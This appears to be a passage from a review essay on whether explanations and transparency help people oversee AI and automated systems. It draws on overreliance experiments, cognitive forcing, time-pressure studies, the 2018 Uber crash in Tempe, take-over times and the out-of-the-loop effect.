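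The maze belongs with the encyclopedia, because finding a path may take a long search, while checking one takes a single pass along it. Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Checking the path can confirm the AI's exit but can't rule it out, since a path that crosses a wall shows only that the AI's reasoning failed. The person must then still search. In Fok's variation, the AI has to name the nearest of three exits. Drawing only the path to that exit would hardly help, because the person would still have to find the other two to compare lengths. Drawing all three would let them check the answer at a glance.

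Fok supports the argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, which shows whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they outperformed both even without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. At least one of their five successes is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues had listed that experiment, on quiz questions, among the studies in which people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone. The factory heatmaps that helped Siemens workers catch faulty boards fit the argument better, since a worker could check the AI's verdict by looking at the marked component.

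*Explanations are a Means to an End* rejects the claim that explanations must be verifiable. For example, a notice that a tool is unreliable on scans from one old scanner doesn't reveal whether this patient has a bleed, but it can prompt the radiologist to trust their own reading. That seems right, and Fok accepts that exposing a serious flaw in the model can occasionally help. The two papers also apply different standards. In a task with fake hotel reviews, heatmaps raised people's accuracy without letting them verify anything, which *Explanations are a Means to an End* counts as a benefit. Fok's paper counts the same experiment as a failure because people with the AI reached only 74.6%, according to Bansal and colleagues, well below the AI's 87%.

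### What an ideal reasoner would gain

The same paper contains a proof that explanations are worth nothing to a perfectly rational person. Let $V$ be the information someone has, $s$ the true state of affairs (bleed or no bleed), $a$ an action and $u(a,s)$ the value of its result. The best average result anyone can achieve with that information is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

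The person looks at the information, works out how likely each state is, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Now let $X$ be the input, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ the explanation. Software computes $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, so the same input and prediction always produce the same explanation. Someone who already has both learns nothing more about $s$ from seeing $Z$, and therefore

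$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

Suppose that among scans that show a certain faint line and a metal clip and set off the alarm, 30% show a real bleed. An ideal reasoner who sees the line, the clip and the alarm puts the chance of a bleed at 30%. A heatmap that marks the clip doesn't change this estimate, because every scan of this kind gets the same heatmap. But a tired radiologist who overlooked the clip might have put the chance at 90%, and seeing it marked on the heatmap could bring that estimate down to 30%.

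Any gain must therefore come from a human limit. The paper describes two kinds of imperfect reasoner: one who takes in only a blurred version of the input, and one who has the right beliefs but does not always choose the best action. An explanation can help the first if its connection to the truth is easier to grasp than that of the raw input. Losses also come from human limits, because an ideal reasoner would ignore the explanation and so could never do worse with it.

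Explanations may still help people despite this proof. An ideal reasoner with all of the model's inputs gains nothing from its prediction either, yet predictions help real people a good deal. The ideal reasoner also knows exactly how often each kind of scan goes with a bleed. No radiologist knows this, so a display of similar past cases can teach a radiologist something. The proof also assumes that the person can see everything the model saw. A plant controller with a summary screen may not see the hundreds of sensor readings that a model uses, so an explanation that names a faulty sensor would tell the controller something new.

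### Knowing one's own limits

People deciding whether to accept advice also need some idea of how good their own judgement is. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) found that physicians evaluating an AI's advice sometimes based their decisions on beliefs instead of the data, or searched the available information only superficially.

von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested whether explanations make people better judges of their own ability. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four flats, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. All the agents read what kind of model the AI was and which eight features of a flat it used, and saw its predicted prices for three example flats. A randomly chosen group also got explanations, mainly graphs of how each feature, such as living space, affected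 the AI's prices in general. The agents then chose, flat by flat, whether to make the prediction themselves or leave it to the AI, whose answers they could not see.

The agents overestimated their success rate by 43.3 percentage points without the graphs and by 29.3 with them. Their average confidence fell from 54.2% to 43.7%, while their ability to price flats did not improve significantly. They also left more cases to the AI and were better at choosing which ones. In this experiment and a second one on loans, with 200 finance professionals, the effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the person's own.

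This is a real benefit of explanations, and a person can get it before any decision is due. But the agents never had to judge a particular answer from the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes. Lower confidence in their own judgment might even make mistakes harder to catch. An estate agent who has learned to doubt their own prices should rely more on a model that prices better than they do, but a radiologist with similar doubts may hesitate to overrule a tool that has missed a bleed.

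### Making people think first

If people skip the check because it takes effort, a designer can make it harder to skip. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient.

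Some participants saw the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. With forcing, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
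| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did far better on those meals. It made no significant difference across all meals, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly on about 72% of meals if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% with forcing. The gap between how often people rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice, the measure used earlier, rose from roughly 8 percentage points to 19. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more discerning as well as more sceptical, though many who rejected a wrong suggestion then chose another wrong ingredient.

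The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is the best of them. Deciding first is attractive under the cost model because someone who has already worked out an answer can easily compare it with the AI's. But Cabitza (2023) found that medical diagnoses were more accurate when people saw the AI's advice first than when they made their own judgement first, perhaps because people who have committed to a diagnosis are slow to give it up when the AI is right. Conti's review supports the general approach, reporting that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong recommendations.

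Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also trusted and preferred them slightly less, although those two differences could be due to chance. The participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system least. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to people who don't, at least on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement.

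The amount of time added depends on the design. Making people wait for the advice added 30 seconds to every meal, while making them decide first meant they had to do the whole task unaided before seeing it. Bansal and colleagues point out that holding back the AI's answer in this way may eliminate any gain in speed.

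## How much time is there to intervene, and how much of it does an explanation use?

Cognitive forcing can add half a minute to a decision. That delay hardly matters to someone choosing ingredients for a meal, but a person supervising an automated car may have only a few seconds. The crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, shows how little time there can be, because the car recorded what its software was doing as it approached a pedestrian.

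### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, sets out the sequence in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, with one operator behind the wheel. A woman was walking across the road, away from any crosswalk, pushing a bicycle. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her:

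| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
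| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no data showing that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no signal that this second had started. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system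 sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of this distraction. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

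The car showed its route and movement on a tablet but displayed no explanation of the system's decisions, so the crash is not evidence that explanations fail. Even an excellent explanation would have been little use to an operator who was looking at a phone. But the recorded data show how little time an operator would have had to read one.

### A budget of about four seconds

The time budget ends at the last moment when braking could still have stopped the car short of the woman. Just before the crash it was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and at that rate the stopping distance is

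$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

At full speed the car covers 26 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so braking had to start 1.4 seconds before impact. After the first detection, the operator had 5.6 − 1.4 = 4.2 seconds to notice the woman, judge that the car would not stop for her, decide what to do and press the brake.

The NTSB calculates 3.5 seconds by assuming harder braking, about 9 m/s², which stops the car in 2.1 seconds, and subtracting all of that time from 5.6 seconds. This is cautious because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so braking can start later. With the harder braking, the method used above would give about 4.5 seconds.

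The time available falls much more if it is counted from when a driver would probably have seen the woman. At 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still in a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight at 3.9 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds by the first calculation and 1.9 by the NTSB's. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

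A late intervention could still have reduced the harm. If the car had started braking at 7 m/s² one second before the impact, it would have hit the woman at about 22 mph instead of 43, ignoring the time brakes need to reach full force. The operator looked up at about that moment but had no time left to react.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it was already too late to stop by braking at 7 m/s². Before that, a display that accurately explained the system's reasoning would mostly have shown an object standing still or moving along another lane. The constant changes in classification might have made an attentive operator suspicious, but an operator who believed the display would have had less reason to brake than one who looked at the road.

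The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched them off while it was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with these systems on, using 20 variations of the woman's walk. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving a driver only 1.1 seconds to start braking at 7 m/s² and still stop in time. The automatic brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. They prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, slowing the car gave the woman time to get out of its way. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that braking without waiting for a person could have saved her.

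### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers need to take control of an automated car. The studies had 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Take-over time runs from an alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. The mean of the 520 group averages reported was 2.72 seconds. In Tempe, that would have left about 1.5 of the 4.2 seconds.

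The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds, while the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. To find out what else makes a difference, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Large time budget instead of a small one | +1.35 s |
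| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for alert type each come from five or fewer studies. The operator in Tempe apparently had the phone in the centre console, so the delay for handheld devices may not apply, but the alert came too late to help.

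Drivers respond faster when they have to. In the most urgent situations, with 8 seconds or less before a collision, they took 2.25 seconds on average. Part of the 2.72 seconds is therefore time that drivers choose to take, and a driver who has to read something might save some time in the rest of the response.

However, these experiments made the driver's task easier than an operator's usually is. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car signaled the driver to take over, so the driver had little need to judge whether the automation was wrong. The measured response time also ended at the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedal, whether or not it was the right one.

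In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations that a car give its driver between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. Driving researchers usually count up to the collision instead of the last useful moment to brake, so the comparable figure for Tempe is 5.6 seconds from the first detection, or 3.9 from the end of the curve. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds, but in one of them drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

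The recommended budgets left an average of 6 seconds after the driver's first action, more than twice the take-over time. Drivers need this margin to complete the manoeuvre without swerving or braking too hard. But if the alert comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm.

Drivers responded faster in some data from real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers recorded. These drivers were presumably watching the road more closely than people in a simulator who have been told to read or watch a film.

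Take-over times also have a long tail of slow responses. Liang and colleagues list results from a 2016 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which young drivers with no other task responded to a sound. They took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.97, and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If the times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, we can estimate how many of these drivers would have missed a budget of 4.2 seconds, and how many more would have missed it if they had first spent time on an explanation:

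| Time spent on an explanation | Too late, light traffic | Too late, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 24% |
| 1 second | 22% | 55% |
| 2 seconds | 60% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the explanation doesn't speed up any other step. For the operator to intervene within this time budget, the explanation would have to save almost as much time as it uses.

### How long people look at an explanation

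Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how long people spend on explanations without time pressure. They asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first prediction from a table of facts about the student, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Some saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw how much each fact had contributed to it, shown as coloured highlighting on the table, a bar chart or written text.

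People shown highlighting took 1.9 times as long to make the final choice as people shown no explanation. Those shown the bar chart took 3.2 times as long, and those shown the text took 4.0 times as long. In the baseline case of the study's statistical model, someone without an explanation needed about 4 seconds to respond to a suggestion they disagreed with. The ratios imply roughly 8 seconds with highlighting, 13 with the bar chart and 16 with the text.

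Highlighting is the closest of the three to a heatmap, and the extra 3.5 seconds or so it took would use up most of the time available in Tempe. The text would take almost four times the total available. But people in the study weren't hurried, and they would surely read faster with a collision ahead. Also, the text and the bar chart came from a second round of the study, which used a different AI, so some of the difference in time may not be due to the format.

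The extra time did not make people much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. People with no experience of AI who read a text explanation spent the longest on it. Of these, 73.3% switched from a correct first choice to the AI's wrong one, and 76.7% switched from a wrong first choice to the AI's correct one.

Other experiments found little or no delay. At the Siemens factory, workers took about five seconds per circuit board with or without a heatmap. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the type of explanation affected response times, but mainly because participants took much longer with one version designed to be very persuasive than with the others.

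The difference probably depends on whether the explanation adds something to read or helps with work the person has to do anyway. A factory worker must inspect the whole board, and a heatmap shows them where to start, so the time they spend on the coloured area is part of the inspection. A bar chart about a student is more to study after the table of facts. For a driver who is already looking at the road, a mark on the windscreen around a pedestrian might work like the factory heatmap, while a sentence on a tablet would force the driver to look away.

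The format of an explanation also affects how much it delays a decision. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations meant to be read at a glance on very small screens. Every version delayed people's choices, but arranging the content in a fixed structure cut the delay by more than half compared with unstructured text. Designers can therefore save busy operators time without removing the explanation.

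### Deciding against a timer

Time pressure may also change how people use an explanation. The cost model described earlier predicts that people facing a deadline will check less and accept more wrong answers, because they have less time to spare.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this with puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named a symptom as its reason, and people could check that reason against the rules.

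Some participants saw the recommendation and the reason immediately, while others had to give their own answer first. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One covered the whole session. The other allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, though participants could still answer after that.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers or without them. The best answer earned full marks and the second-best earned half. Overreliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

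| Support | Score, without → with timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Advice and reason first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the advice before answering, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008), even though the explanation was easy to check, the kind that should help most. Under time pressure, these people also overrelied significantly more than those who answered before seeing the advice.

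The AI nevertheless helped most under time pressure. People who saw its advice first scored 11 points higher than people with no help when there were no timers, and 23 points higher when there were. They were also faster than people who had to answer before seeing it. Showing the advice immediately was a good choice for raising the average score, but it is a worse one if the person is there mainly to catch the AI's errors.

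The first experiment found a weaker effect. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with timers kept much the same pace after the timers disappeared, which would have hidden part of the effect. This also suggests that habits formed under time pressure can persist after the pressure ends.

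Neither experiment included a group that saw recommendations without explanations. The results therefore show that people given explanations accept more bad advice under time pressure, but not that the explanations cause this. Advice alone might have had the same effect, or a larger one. The participants were also solving unfamiliar puzzles in about 40 seconds each, which is little time for a puzzle but ten times as long as the operator had in Tempe.

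### Pressure before and after the advice

A person who answers before seeing the AI's advice can run short of time while forming an opinion or while deciding whether to change it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for each step separately. The effect of time for the first answer depended on the task. With more time for the final decision, people were more likely to follow the AI, though they tended to keep their first answer.

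Time pressure at the end therefore made people follow the AI less, whereas the people in the puzzle experiment who saw the advice first followed bad advice more. A plausible reason is that people in a hurry stay with the answer they already have, whether it came from the AI or was their own, which psychologists call anchoring. If so, asking operators to decide first would protect them from some of the system's errors under pressure, but would also make it harder for the system to correct theirs.

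The second puzzle experiment doesn't fit this account perfectly. Overreliance also rose a little under time pressure among people who answered first, from 36% to 44%. But the timers in that experiment covered both stages, so the two effects may have been mixed.

Experts under time pressure also lean towards the AI's answers, at least slightly. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task, this time seeing an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images.

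The researchers measured how far each expert moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper that appears to cover the same experiment, gives averages of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. The difference is statistically significant but small. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw 60% from the AI would settle on about 50% without the limit and 51% with it.

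In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm the time limit did when they worked alone. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The study tested predictions and not explanations, so its results suggest that a deadline can increase reliance on an AI whether or not it gives reasons.

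### When there are minutes or hours

The 16 seconds that an unhurried person might spend reading a written explanation are less than 3% of ten minutes. A plant controller with ten minutes can read the explanation, compare it with other instruments and call a colleague. A radiologist with an hour can look up the patient's earlier scans. In such cases the explanation doesn't have to be quick to read, as long as it is useful.

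The time an explanation takes then matters mainly because it adds up across cases. If a written explanation adds 12 seconds to each scan, a radiologist who reads 100 scans spends an extra 20 minutes. That may be acceptable if the explanations prevent a serious mistake, but the patients at the end of the queue wait longer, and a radiologist who is behind schedule will be tempted to stop reading the explanations.

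*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes focusing people's time on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, by giving them longer when its confidence is low and less time otherwise. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the research behind this proposal found that extra time led people to rely less on the AI's answer and more on their own knowledge. But a network can be both confident and wrong. If a tool misses a thin bleed and reports a normal scan with 99% confidence, the radiologist would get the least time to catch the error.

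People also don't always use the time they have. Participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues had no deadline, yet in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the obviously wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

In that case the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, which may be why so few people read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This saves time when both are right. But if a radiologist and the tool have both missed the same bleed, the radiologist has little reason to open the explanation, however much time is available.

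## Can the operator of a running system see a failure coming?

The operator of a running system, such as a pilot or a plant controller, has to keep up with a constantly changing situation, whereas a radiologist studies a brain scan that stays the same. Often nothing on the screen indicates that a decision is due, and the right decision may be to do nothing for hours.

Psychologists call an operator's grasp of what is happening "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A controller might see that a tank is 70% full, understand that the level is rising because a valve has stuck, and expect the tank to overflow in ten minutes. An operator who expects a failure can decide what to do before it starts and then needs time only to act, while one who has lost track must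 first work out what state the plant is in.

### Out of the loop

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that could not be automated, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do so. Yet they usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

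The operator also loses track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that controllers used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over after an alarm doesn't have time to do this. Careful monitoring is a poor substitute for control, because people cannot watch closely for rare events for more than about half an hour. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens.

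Automatic control can hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak. The controller opens the inflow valve slightly to compensate, and the level stays at 70%. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening until it is fully open, and then the level suddenly drops. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until most of the time to act has passed.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of Bainbridge's argument in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of a program, which gave advice in some conditions and made all the decisions in others. Then the program failed and they had to continue alone. People who had left more to the program did worse after the failure and had understood less of the situation, although their workload ratings did not differ. The harm was smaller when people had kept some part in the decisions. The experiment was too short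 for skills to fade, so the likely cause is that people take in less when they watch decisions than when they make them.

### More automation, worse recovery

Researchers later pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step or took on later steps. In a hospital, for example, the steps might be drawing attention to abnormal symptoms, combining them into a diagnosis, recommending a treatment, and giving it through an infusion pump.

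Because the experiments measured very different things, the analysis used only the order of the results. Its statistic, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of conditions in an experiment:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and $D$ is the number in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means scores always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell. The version for data with ties adds a correction.

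| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped with routine work but hurt performance when people had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, so the effect is less consistent than the average suggests. The effect on workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

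The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this change, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a rule about where to stop automating.

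The failures in this analysis were also complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. A system that keeps running but does the wrong thing would be harder to notice. The results show how well people recover from a failure, but not whether they could have seen it coming.

### Guessing how a landing will end

The spaceship experiment by Kandul and colleagues, described at the start, directly measured how well people could predict whether a landing would succeed. The students first played the game for 30 rounds with feedback, landing safely 10.5% of the time on average. They then predicted the outcomes of 20 recorded landings by the neural network and 20 by a human pilot. Both pilots succeeded in 60% of their landings. Only one of the two groups of students knew which pilot was flying.

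| Landings | Correct guesses, network | Correct guesses, human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, students knew who was flying | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successes, students knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failures, students did not know | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Successes, students did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% |

The network was harder to predict in every row. The difference appeared whether or not students knew who was flying, so it probably came from the network's unusual way of landing and not from the students' beliefs about machines.

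An operator needs to tell failures from successes, and the students could barely do this for the network. Students who knew whether the network or the human was flying predicted failure for 54.2% of the network's failed landings and 38.4% of its successful ones, a gap of 15.8 points. The gap was 35.7 points for the human pilot. If these students could have aborted every network landing they expected to fail, they would have stopped about 4.3 of the 8 failures and 4.6 of the 12 successes. Their predictions were correct about 59% of the time over all 20 network landings, slightly below the 60% they would have scored by always predicting success.

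The students overlooked the difference between the two pilots, but they weren't overconfident. On average, they estimated fairly accurately how many of their guesses about the network were right, and slightly underestimated the number for the human pilot. Students who were better at landing the spaceship thought they were better at predicting too, but they weren't. Bainbridge recommended that operators keep up their skills by regularly controlling the process themselves. That may help them take over, but this result suggests it won't necessarily help them foresee the failures of a network that does the task differently. However, the students had only thirty rounds of practice, while real operators have years.

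The students saw no explanations, so the experiment gives only a baseline for people who can only watch. They might have done much better if the screen had shown that the network's strategy was to touch down outside the flags and slide in between them. They also could not intervene, and the recordings stopped at random points, so the results don't show how early a person would notice a failing landing or whether there would still be time to save it.

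### Showing what the automation is doing

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* defines automation transparency as a display, during operation, of what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A widely used design model by Chen and colleagues (2014) has three levels that correspond to Endsley's: the system's current goals and actions, its reasons, and the outcomes it projects. For the leaking tank, the display might show that the controller is holding the level at 70%, that it has opened the valve to 85% because water is leaving faster than usual, and that the valve will be fully open in six minutes. This would expose the fault while the level still looked normal.

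*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five early experiments on showing operators a system's reasoning. This generally improved their performance, but in some experiments additional information made it worse. Only one experiment measured situation awareness, which improved when the display gave reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also described how uncertain the system was.

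A 2022 review of 17 controlled experiments found an overall trend in favour of transparency. With more transparency, awareness and performance tended to improve, without extra mental workload, among people who responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The review did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored a system, whose position is the closest to that of the students watching the landings.

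*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes an attempt to estimate the average effect of transparency and test whether it differs from zero, which a trend across experiments does not show. The search found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but some did not report their data in a form that could be pooled. One of the resulting analyses combined ten studies. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, those ten do not show that transparency improves performance on average.

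Transparency may still have a modest benefit, which ten studies can easily miss, especially when many of them defined "transparency" differently. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that journals had published mainly favourable results. Still, the analysis makes it hard to defend transparency as a general rule for designers. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning model to help them judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. Graphs of the model's most important inputs, its decision rules, or both brought no detectable benefit in performance, reliance, trust or workload.

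### Visible errors that people still accepted

A later experiment shows that transparency can improve decisions without helping people catch failures. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students assigned drones and other uncrewed vehicles to 200 missions. For each mission, a decision aid recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time, and students learned after every mission whether it had been right.

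In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed the aid's calculations, including each factor the aid had considered, such as rain on the route. This made errors visible, because if the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's graph.

With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations. They distinguished right from wrong recommendations better overall but also became more inclined to agree. The fuller display evidently helped students confirm good advice, but to spot a missing symbol they had to compare the graph with the map.

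Half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, so they gained nothing overall.

An aid's reliability may determine whether people look closely enough to catch its errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Fuller displays helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. This is a problem for designers, because operators are most likely to be supervising systems that rarely fail. The result also fits the idea that people check less when they expect fewer errors.

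These participants were students judging one mission at a time, so they had no ongoing situation to lose track of. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that more realistic studies with experts, including soldiers, ship's navigators and nuclear plant operators, have generally found that transparency improves performance. The favourable evidence therefore extends beyond simple tasks, but better overall performance doesn't establish that experts caught more failures.

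### Army pilots and a panel about workload

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested transparency on 24 US Army aviators doing several tasks at once. In a simple simulator, they tracked a moving target, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel. When the software estimated that they had too much to do, it either proposed automating a task or automated it without asking, depending on the session. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload, the thresholds for switching tasks and some settings the pilots could change.

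The simulation froze at intervals and asked the pilots about the situation. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Panel | Who decided to automate | Understanding | Predicting what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Software | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Hidden | Pilot | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Shown | Software | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Shown | Pilot | 0.82 | 0.54 |

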